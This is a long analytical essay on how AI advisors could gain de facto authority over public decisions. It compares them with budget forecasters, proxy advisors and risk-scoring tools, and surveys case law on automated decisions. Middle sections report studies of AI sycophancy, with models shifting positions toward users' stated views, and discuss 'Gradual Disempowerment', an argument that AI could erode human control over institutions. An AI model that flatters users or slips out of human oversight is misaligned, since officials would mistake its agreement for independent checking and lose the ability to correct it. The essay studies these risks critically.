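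The model of an official who checks less when her adviser improves predicts that past accuracy will increase deference. There is little direct field evidence for this, because none of the override rates comes with a measure of whether officials followed the tool more as its record improved. The experiments suggest that deference depends more on what people have seen of a tool's record than on the record itself. People are likely to defer most to a tool that is often right and whose mistakes stay hidden. VioGén's lowest rating comes close to this. A new report almost never follows it, and if a woman suffers further violence but doesn't go back to the police, the mistake doesn't appear in the record.

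Finally, an organisation's rules can produce deference that has little to do with psychology. Yasseri and colleagues argue that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, and the case of VioGén supports this. Police officers and judges receive the same risk level from the software. Officers must treat that level as a minimum and apply the measures attached to it, so part of VioGén's authority over the police is formal. Judges may ignore it, and many say they rely mostly on other evidence.

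## Where AI advisors differ from budget forecasters

VioGén's authority over Spanish police rests partly on a rule, and so does the OBR's over British chancellors. No comparable rule tells a minister to follow a chatbot. If AI advisors are to gain de facto authority over policy anyway, it has to build up without anyone granting it. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Checking the advice costs more than accepting it.
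2. One output becomes the reference that everyone uses.
3. Anyone who departs from it risks blame.
4. Nobody answers for the output if it is wrong.

Individual officials defer because checking takes a lot of work. They all defer to the same figure because colleagues and reviewers judge every proposal against it. The few who do check don't act on what they find because they fear blame. Errors last longer when nobody has to answer for them.

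| Premise | Budget forecasters | AI advisors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs more than accepting | True: few legislators could rebuild a cost estimate | True, often by a wide margin |
| One output becomes the common reference | True, often because a rule refers to it | Rarely true |
| Departing from it carries blame | True in Britain since 2022, much less so for a united majority in Congress | True mainly where an organisation records the advice |
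| Nobody answers for the output | False: legislators question the people in charge | Mostly true |

The last premise is false for the budget forecasters, who answer for their work. MPs question the OBR's leaders about their forecasts, and Hughes resigned, though over the Budget leak rather than a bad forecast. The forecasters gained their influence anyway, so an adviser can acquire de facto authority while being accountable. Accountability matters more once the adviser has that authority, when somebody has to defend or correct an estimate.

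The first premise is the easiest to accept for AI. The $8 forecast about colds drew on 212 sources, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 35 hours.

Blame is harder to judge. An official who ignores a chatbot's answer risks little if nobody knows she asked. She risks more once her department adopts a tool and logs its recommendations, as Polish job centres did, because a supervisor can then ask why she departed from one. The official who signs a decision is responsible for it but may be unable to explain the advice behind it.

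### Why AI advice may have less hold

The comparison with budget forecasters is weakest where it assumes that AI advisors give everyone the same figure to work from. Congress normally gets one official score for a bill, but an official who dislikes ChatGPT's answer can ask Claude or reword the question. Two officials who ask separately may never learn that they got different figures, and their colleagues don't have to accept either one.

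This protection could disappear quickly. If a finance ministry required every grant application to include a forecast from one particular AI system, that system would have much the same position as the OBR. Rivalry between systems could also help create a common reference. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI forecasters may keep disagreeing because of bias or political pressure, and that prediction markets will then combine their bets into the "canonical" figure.

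Alexander also doubts that people will listen. He reports seeing smart, technically skilled people post false opinions every day that they could have corrected by quickly asking an AI, sometimes one they are building themselves. This is one writer's impression of social media, where people often care more about winning an argument than learning, but it is a reason to doubt that AI will soon settle public disputes. Gatekeeping requires persuading far fewer people, because the official who draws up the options can drop one without convincing anyone else.

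### Why it may have more

Budget forecasters limit how many measures they analyse. The Dutch CPB, for example, leaves out most small ones. But a junior official can ask an AI advisor about a measure as small as a €2m pilot scheme before she mentions it to anyone.

An official with ten policy ideas might ask an AI advisor which are most likely to work and take the top three to her minister. The files would contain no record of the other seven. If the AI was wrong about one of them, nobody would find out, because nobody would try it. The Congressional Budget Office also keeps its early estimates confidential, but its analysts know what they told a committee and can correct it later.

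The vendor's influence comes even earlier. Park distinguishes three levels of control: the vendor trains the model, the organisation writes its instructions, and the user asks questions. An organisation that rents a model can control only the instructions and the questions. To see how much this matters, Park gave models 20 business dilemmas and then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is rising but still within the legal limit, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring it, or stop production to find the source.

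Before alignment training, the open model in Park's comparison switched to the riskier or more commercial option in 67% of the cases where it had first preferred the cautious one. After training, it switched in 9%. A small GPT model switched in 25% and a small Claude model in under 2%.

Rigidity is not necessarily a fault, since many people would want a model to resist pressure to keep a contaminated plant running. But the vendor chose how rigid the model would be, and an organisation may be unable to get it to recommend a different decision, even with a good reason for one. The training also changed whose interests the open model ranked first. Shareholders fell from 69% of answers to 28%, while customers rose from 8% to 42%.

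Vendors can also change a model without telling its users what has changed. When the OBR cut its productivity assumption, it published the new figure, and critics could argue about it. An official who gets a forecast of 60% from an AI advisor in March and 45% in October may not know whether the evidence changed or the model did, and has no director to ask. A chatbot will explain its figure, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model produced the figure.

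AI advisors seem less likely than the OBR to control a government's largest decisions, which many people watch and argue about. They are more likely to influence small choices made early, about which forecasters were never consulted.

### Do rival systems correct each other?

Asking a second system helps only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

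Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on questions with four possible answers. If their errors are independent, only about one in 240 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 6% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. About one in 25 of the answers they agree on will then be wrong. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, since either system alone is wrong one time in ten, but it is much weaker evidence than the official probably thinks.

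Adding more systems may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a user has no reliable way to tell which one.

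Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found similar evidence for forecasts. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, or 1.3 by Spiro's calculation.

The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two systems that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even though neither leaned towards yes or no. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common fault.

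Spiro also checked whether human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear sign of it. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence either way.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the main challenge to this research, and it shares an author with the study by Kim and colleagues. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the same data, much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

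But Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from how often the models failed it. If all models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the shared errors it is meant to measure. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

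When two AI models both give an official a wrong answer, the second opinion has failed whatever the cause. The cause matters when she decides what to do instead, because a human expert could catch a mistake that comes from a blind spot the models share, but may also fail if the question is hard for everyone.

The evidence is thinner for open-ended work, such as drafting policy options. An earlier paper claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers are strikingly alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined its main example, a request for a metaphor about time. They found one dominant comparison and many rarer ones, and concluded that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained after a stricter test. An official who asks three systems for options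 might therefore get the same main option from each but different alternatives.

Competition between vendors offers the most protection where they have made different choices. When Park's dilemmas involved harm to outsiders, pressure changed the GPT model's recommendation in 78% of cases and the Claude model's in 11%. But without pressure, both had recommended the cautious option every time in all 20 dilemmas, so an official who asked each model once would have found no disagreement.

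### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Systems can also differ because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour whatever the user already seems to believe. AlgorithmWatch's email test could not separate the effect of a politician's party from that of the worries in the email. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied identity and opinion separately by giving 13 models 450 American policy dilemmas with a description of the user's political type, a stated opinion, or both.

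Models shifted their positions in response to both opinions and political labels, but a model that opinions moved easily was not necessarily moved as easily by labels. Assigning a model a political persona changed its starting position but did little to reduce the shift, so a department could not expect to prevent these shifts by instructing its chatbot to be a centrist.

Sycophancy limits an AI advisor's control, because an official who hears her own opinion repeated back is still following her own judgment. It can still do harm, because she may think the advisor has checked her opinion and may cite its answer to colleagues as independent support.

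Talking to a chatbot can moderate people's views even when the chatbot favours them. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 participants worked on tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but people who talked to it still moved away from their initial leanings on average. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations.

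The chatbot brought people closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic did less to bring people together, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to sell it.

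The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that people had missed. Accuracy improved on the tasks that had a right answer. But people with different opinions also became more alike after private conversations with the same adviser. This is a concern for de facto authority because a common reference could form without any published number, and nobody involved would notice that the others had moved in the same direction.

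### Proxy advisors, a private comparison

Large investors faced a similar problem long before chatbots. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can vote on directors and executive pay at all of their annual meetings, but it can't study every vote. Proxy advisors research these votes and recommend how to cast them. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Proxy advisors have no votes of their own, and clients may ignore their recommendations.

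Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen measured ISS's influence in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined companies more closely if their share returns fell below a cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff were therefore more likely to get a negative recommendation than nearly identical companies just above it. Comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation on executive pay reduced shareholder support by 25 percentage points.

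That is a large effect, but a proposal that would have won 90% of votes still passes with 65%. The effect also depends on the kind of vote. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan estimated it at 6 to 10 points for uncontested director elections, after allowing for faults that investors would have punished anyway. Large investors often depart from the recommendations, according to *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

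David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015) that many companies also changed their executives' pay before the shareholder vote to fit the advisors' known policies. This closely resembles a committee redrafting a bill to get a better score, even though no statute had put these private advisory firms in charge of pay.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using both firms for its American votes. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls it the first large asset manager to do so and puts its assets at about $4 trillion, while Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, gives more than $7 trillion. An internal AI platform called Proxy IQ replaced the two firms. The change followed an executive order from Donald Trump that aimed to curb the advisors' influence.

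Lawyers describe the role of JPMorgan's Proxy IQ platform in two ways. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that it will analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. Paul, Weiss writes that JPMorgan will rely on AI tools to do research and "make voting decisions". Proxy IQ is an AI advisor that could acquire de facto authority if portfolio managers make the decisions, but if the software does, JPMorgan has delegated the votes to it. With thousands of meetings, many in the same few months, the difference could be small in practice.

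Replacing a shared advisor with an internal one weakens the common reference, at least for now. That may please the US Justice Department, which cited concerns about concentrated power in the market when it withdrew a 1987 letter that had ruled out enforcement against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. But ISS publishes its voting guidelines, so companies know what it wants and critics can object. If other investors build private tools on the same few language models, their votes could become correlated again without any published policy to criticise. The old advisors are also adopting AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis is merging with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company.

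### The "Chancellor Trap"

Some writers see such changes as part of a gradual loss of human control. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that rulers can keep the right to decide while the people or systems that prepare their decisions gain the power to govern. Niu illustrates this with three episodes from Chinese history.

Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, so everyone learned that contradicting him was dangerous. Under the Tang, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military papers past a slow civil service, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. The founding Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, but he could not handle all the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching draft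 replies to incoming documents, and later emperors usually approved the drafts.

The Ming case fits the first premise well, since approving a draft took a stroke of red ink and rejecting it meant writing another. The Qin case fits the third, but less closely, because Zhao Gao was deliberately terrorising his rivals. Niu chose the three cases to show how intermediaries gain power, so they aren't evidence of how often it happens. A fair test would also include rulers who used secretaries and stayed in control.

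Niu also tests the prediction that capable digital governments absorb AI failures internally, so the public hears of fewer. The data are 80 observations from ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu compares each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

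This result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second calculation is, but it uses only the six countries that had incidents in some years and not in others. Among countries with incidents, better online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents.

Even a firm correlation would be weak evidence of hidden failures. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures one year and the press reports half of them. The next year, the press reports five. There may have been ten failures, with half reported as before, or 20 again, with only a quarter reported, and the database would contain five entries in either case. Niu accepts that the data can't rule out that countries with fewer reported failures are safer.

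The measures also match the theory only loosely. The database includes failures by private companies, such as driverless car crashes, which better online government services, such as passport renewal, would not hide. The index doesn't measure whether officials use AI advice. A better study would count failures without relying on the press, for example by auditing a random sample of decisions in several countries, and then check what share had become public.

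Niu points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients. Both did great harm in highly digitised states before the public understood what was happening. They show that failures can stay hidden for years, but not that this happens more often in digital governments than in paper-based ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

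Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a much broader claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to citizens, even if elections and property rights remain. Changes in one area would reinforce those in another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers could use its profits to lobby for weaker labour laws. They think people's loss of influence could be permanent and could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

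AI advice is a small part of this account, and the four premises could be true even if the rest of it is not. For example, officials might defer to AI on grant applications while voters kept firm control of the government.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that the outcome is unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and help them protect their position. On this view, the main danger is still AI that doesn't do what people want, a problem researchers were already working on. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition could keep people from acting on such warnings. A government might see that it was becoming dependent on AI and continue anyway, because its rivals would gain if it stopped.

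Another objection is that institutions don't respond only to people they need. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes and protect their pensions. Oil money is a rough test because it makes a state less dependent on its taxpayers. Many oil states are undemocratic, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one reason to listen to citizens. It is less clear that they could survive losing most of those reasons within a few decades.

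## How the law treats advice that settles a decision

Courts could limit the influence of AI advisors, but most of their rules apply to decisions, not advice. A person who is denied a benefit can ask the office for its reasons and appeal. She usually has no such rights against the advisor who recommended the refusal, because an advisor has no formal authority and so legally makes no decision. An office could therefore follow every rule for making decisions even though a recommendation outside those rules determined the outcome.

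Judges and regulators have tried several approaches to this problem. The approaches differ in how much influence advice must have before it counts as a decision, and in who is then responsible for it.

### A report the president had to obey

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court considered estimates that led to binding orders. Under the deficit law of 1985, the CBO and the White House budget office sent a joint report on the deficit and the necessary cuts to the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's audit office. He had to give their figures "due regard" but used his own judgment in preparing a report for the president. The president had to order the cuts in that report and could not "modify or recalculate" its figures.

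Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing, and a union whose members had lost cost-of-living increases also sued. Seven of the nine justices found the procedure unconstitutional. In the main opinion, the Court reasoned that calculating the cuts was executive work because it meant interpreting the law and judging the facts. But Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons as broad as "inefficiency", so he answered to Congress, which may not carry out the laws it passes.

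The ruling did not change the estimates. Under the 1985 law's fallback procedure, the same joint report went to a special committee of Congress, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. The cuts would take effect only if both chambers passed the resolution and the president signed it. Soon after the ruling, Congress voted to reaffirm the $11.7 billion of cuts that the president had ordered for 1986. The vote returned formal authority to where the Constitution requires it without changing the cuts. In 1987 Congress gave the final calculation to the White House budget office, which answers to the president, and the CBO's report became purely advisory.

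In *Bowsher*, the US Supreme Court took one kind of informal pressure seriously. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought Congress was unlikely ever to remove a Comptroller General. The majority replied that an official will try to please whoever can dismiss him, even if nobody uses that power. A committee that rewrites a bill to get a better CBO score is also responding to pressure, but *Bowsher* doesn't apply because the CBO has no legal power over the committee.

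### Can advice itself be power?

In 1993, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* that Congress had acted unconstitutionally by putting two of its own officials on the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, even though they could not vote. The commission argued that the officials' role was only to inform and advise. The court replied that advice "surely implies influence", and that Congress must keep its influence to its legislative role.

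The same court went further the next year in a case about Washington's airports. It struck down a review board made up of members of Congress, even though Congress had already taken away the board's veto. The board could still make recommendations and delay decisions.

These rulings support the view that someone can exercise government power without a vote or a veto. But they concern one branch of government placing its people inside another. The CBO advises the branch it belongs to, and a ministry that buys an AI advisor is not bringing in people from another branch. The rulings might matter if Congress made agencies use a forecasting system that a congressional office controlled.

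The principle would be hard to extend much further. If influence alone made someone a holder of public power, the rule would also cover lobbyists, think tanks and any economist a minister trusts. A court would need a way to tell ordinary advice from advice that settles a decision.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU drew such a line for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad description of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

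Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's score was clearly automated, but the parties disputed whether it was a decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. If the score had counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would also have had no duty to explain the refusal, because it would not have made the decision. The bank could not have explained it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

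This is probably the clearest recognition of de facto authority in any of these rules, because SCHUFA had no formal right to refuse anyone a loan. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which generally include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

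The Court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. A scoring company whose clients sometimes lend to people with low scores could argue that they rely on its scores less strongly than the banks in the case did.

### The same test in a benefits office

Suppose a company supplies a benefits office with an AI system that scores how likely each claimant is to qualify and recommends paying or refusing the claim. An official signs every decision letter. Last year the system recommended refusing 1,000 claims, and officials refused 970 of them.

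That looks like "almost all cases", so under the SCHUFA ruling the company would probably be making automated decisions, despite the signatures. The office would need a law that authorises the practice and protects claimants. If officials had refused only 600 of the 1,000, the company would have a much better defence.

But officials might have refused most of the 970 claims anyway. The office could find out by hiding the recommendation from them in a random sample of cases. If officials still refuse about 96% of the claims that the system would refuse, they are hardly drawing on it. If they refuse only 50%, the recommendation is changing the result for nearly half of these claimants. The Court of Justice of the EU did not require such evidence, though it would be the best way to apply the test.

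If the office builds and runs the system itself, there is no outside adviser, and a court would instead look at whether the office's own decision was solely automated. European data protection regulators say that token human review does not stop a decision from being solely automated, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

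The SCHUFA ruling would be harder to apply to a system that only summarises claims. If its summary leaves out a hospital letter, the omission may settle the claim as surely as a low score would. But the ruling was about a probability, and a claimant would struggle to prove that an official had drawn strongly on an omission.

### Later rulings and the plan to change Article 22

The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in plain terms, how the agency had used her data to reach the result. The agency could not meet this duty by giving her a complicated formula, but it might do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. If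 the agency says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A fixed formula can meet this standard far more easily than a chatbot, whose explanations are unreliable.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states also resisted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

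A smaller change survived in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June. An automated decision can be lawful if it is "necessary" for a contract, and companies have been unsure whether automation is necessary when a person could do the job. The draft makes clear that it can be. This would help banks much more than benefits offices, which seldom have a contract with claimants and usually need a law to authorise automated decisions.

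Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could start only after the European Parliament settled its own position. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

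The Commission's package would also let organisations refuse people's requests for their personal data when they abuse the right to make them for purposes other than protecting their data. This could matter as much as the wording of Article 22, because people need information before they can show that a score settled their case. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a trade union institute's warning that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their data rights.

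### Officials who let someone else decide

English administrative law had a version of this problem long before AI. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she has to use it herself. She has fettered her discretion if she follows a fixed policy without considering whether a case is different, and she has acted under dictation if she simply does what somebody else wants.

*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) closely resembles the problem of an adviser with de facto authority. A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to allow it, but his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, and the housing minister refused permission. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. The housing minister could ask for the advice and give it great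 weight, but he could not treat an objection as decisive.

The rule against fettering allows a department that handles many similar applications to have a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, as long as the department will listen to anyone with something new to say. The House of Lords took this view in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* in 1970. A company had spent more than £4m on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and applied for investment grants. The department refused because its policy excluded items costing less than £25, and the Lords upheld the refusal.

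A benefits office could therefore lawfully follow its AI advisor as a routine practice. But it would break the law if an official responded to a hospital letter the system had not read by telling the claimant that the system had already assessed her. An instruction that staff must always follow the system's recommendations would also be open to legal challenge, unless legislation authorised it.

Dictation is difficult to prove because the official will normally write in her letter that she considered everything. A log could provide evidence against this if it showed, for example, that she made 40 approvals in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. Without such a record, a court will usually find it hard to tell agreement from rubber-stamping.

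In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from much of the interest he owed. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the taxpayer could not rely on it. If other courts follow this reasoning, a person could lose a favourable result because no official had considered it.

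### A risk score in a criminal sentence

American courts have handled the problem by asking judges for reasons other than the advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk on all its measures of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not properly challenge the score.

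The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether the person can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must also warn judges about its weaknesses, including that it is based on groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person as high risk.

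A judge who has seen a high score may find the other reasons more convincing because of it. The sentencing judge said later that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin court accepted this. He may have been right, but he had no way to check. One of the justices wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. That distinction is even harder to apply than the SCHUFA test, because a court can at least count how often banks refuse people with low scores.

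### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act regulates the advisor more directly. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that help public authorities judge who is eligible for benefits and those that help police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that these people ever reverse an output, which is a serious weakness given how rarely some officials change a score.

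These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, Parliament and the member states agreed to simplify the law and set a timetable for the high-risk rules, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The new start date for uses such as benefits and policing is 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the changes in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the member states were due to do so on 29 June.

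The Act also gives people a right to know when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert lists this right among those with a fixed start date under the May agreement. Because the right covers systems that help make a decision, it applies whether or not advice itself counts as a decision. But the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. An adviser can have the most influence during preparation, so much of the right's effect will depend on how broadly regulators read that exemption.

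The US government uses a different test for its own agencies. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets extra requirements for AI systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Having a human approve the decision does not by itself exempt the system.

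"A principal basis" seems easier to satisfy than Wisconsin's "determinative" factor, since a decision can have more than one principal basis. But the agency itself decides whether the test is met, and it can also grant waivers. For example, whether the test covers the health department's scan of grant applications depends on what staff do with a flag. If they reject flagged applications, the flag is surely a principal basis, but the department could reasonably say it isn't if they only read those applications more carefully. The memo is an instruction to agencies, and a rejected applicant can't normally enforce it in court.

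### Advice on general policy

Now suppose the benefits ministry asks an AI advisor how to save money. The system estimates that a stricter disability test would save £400m a year, the minister adopts the idea, and 50,000 people lose their benefit. The table compares this advice with the system's recommendation to refuse one person's claim. Each row assumes that the country has the rule listed in that row.

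| Rule | Recommendation to refuse one claim | Estimate behind the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered if the office draws strongly on it | Not covered, because it is not a decision about an individual |
| Fettering and dictation | Covered if the official did not use her own judgement | Covered if the minister uses a power Parliament gave him, but not if Parliament passes the change itself |
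| AI Act human oversight | Covered from December 2027 | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| US "principal basis" test | Covered if the agency accepts that the output is a principal basis | Unclear, since the wording could include policies that affect health or safety |

The law gives the 50,000 people affected by the estimate much less protection than the person affected by the single recommendation. A claimant knows facts about her own life that the office may have got wrong, so it makes sense to hear her. A general policy involves choices about money and priorities, which judges usually leave to people whom voters can remove. Even so, someone who loses her benefit under the stricter test can challenge how the office applied it to her, but not the estimate that led to the test.

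Courts have some control over how governments make policy. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests borrowing the methods that American judges use to review expert agencies. Judges who can't tell whether an agency's rule is right can still check that the agency considered the evidence, responded to the public and gave its true reasons rather than better ones invented afterwards. In a 1977 case that Caputo cites, an appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked fish, partly because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data behind it. An agency that based a rule on an AI forecast could face the same objection if it kept the forecast secret.

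British courts can also intervene when a consultation is unfair. In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the previous government's consultation on a stricter test for incapacity benefits. Ministers had presented the change as a way to help disabled people into work and had not made clear that saving money was a main purpose. If an AI had estimated the savings, the duty to consult fairly might have led ministers to disclose the estimate.

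These controls work only if there is a proposal to challenge. If an official drops a plan for a more generous benefit because of the AI advisor's estimate, the ministry consults nobody and publishes no reasons, and the people who would have gained have no decision to take to court.

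## Checks on the producers of advice

Courts seldom examine the estimate behind a general policy, so the main checks on budget forecasters come from outside the courts. Forecasters avoid giving recommendations, publish their own mistakes, compete with other estimators, accept outside reviews and explain themselves to legislators. AI advisors could face a version of each check, but much of this is still only proposed.

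### Estimates without recommendations

The CBO's rule against recommending policies goes back to a planning meeting that Alice Rivlin held in March 1975, according to Joyce. The CBO explains that policy choices involve value judgments, which it should not make. Elmendorf, the former director, told the Treasury Committee that people are right when they object that nobody elected the director, so the office only analyses what each policy might do.

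Suppose a congressional committee wants to save $10bn and is considering either a higher fuel tax or a cut to a farm subsidy. The CBO can report that the tax would raise $12bn and the cut would save $9bn. It won't say which option is better, so supporters of farmers or drivers will find it harder to accuse it of taking sides.

Most similar offices, generally known as fiscal councils, do recommend policies. Chote told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that 42 of the world's roughly 55 councils do so. An office can evidently do its job without the CBO's rule against making recommendations.

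The rule also does little to limit de facto authority. The CBO's 2009 memo on insurers' medical spending made no recommendation, but the Senate still adopted its figures. An office that takes no position on a policy's merits may even gain influence, because opponents find it harder to dismiss its numbers as partisan.

A department could similarly instruct an AI advisor to estimate the effects of each option and never rank them. This would be hard to enforce, because an official can ask the system which option it would choose, and a chatbot will often answer. Even if it refuses, it still has to select which options to describe. A tester could send the same request in 50 different wordings and count how many replies favour one option. A general rule of this kind for government chatbots is still a proposal.

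### Publishing the errors

British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The CBO also publishes regular reviews of its forecasts and puts the data online so that others can repeat the calculations.

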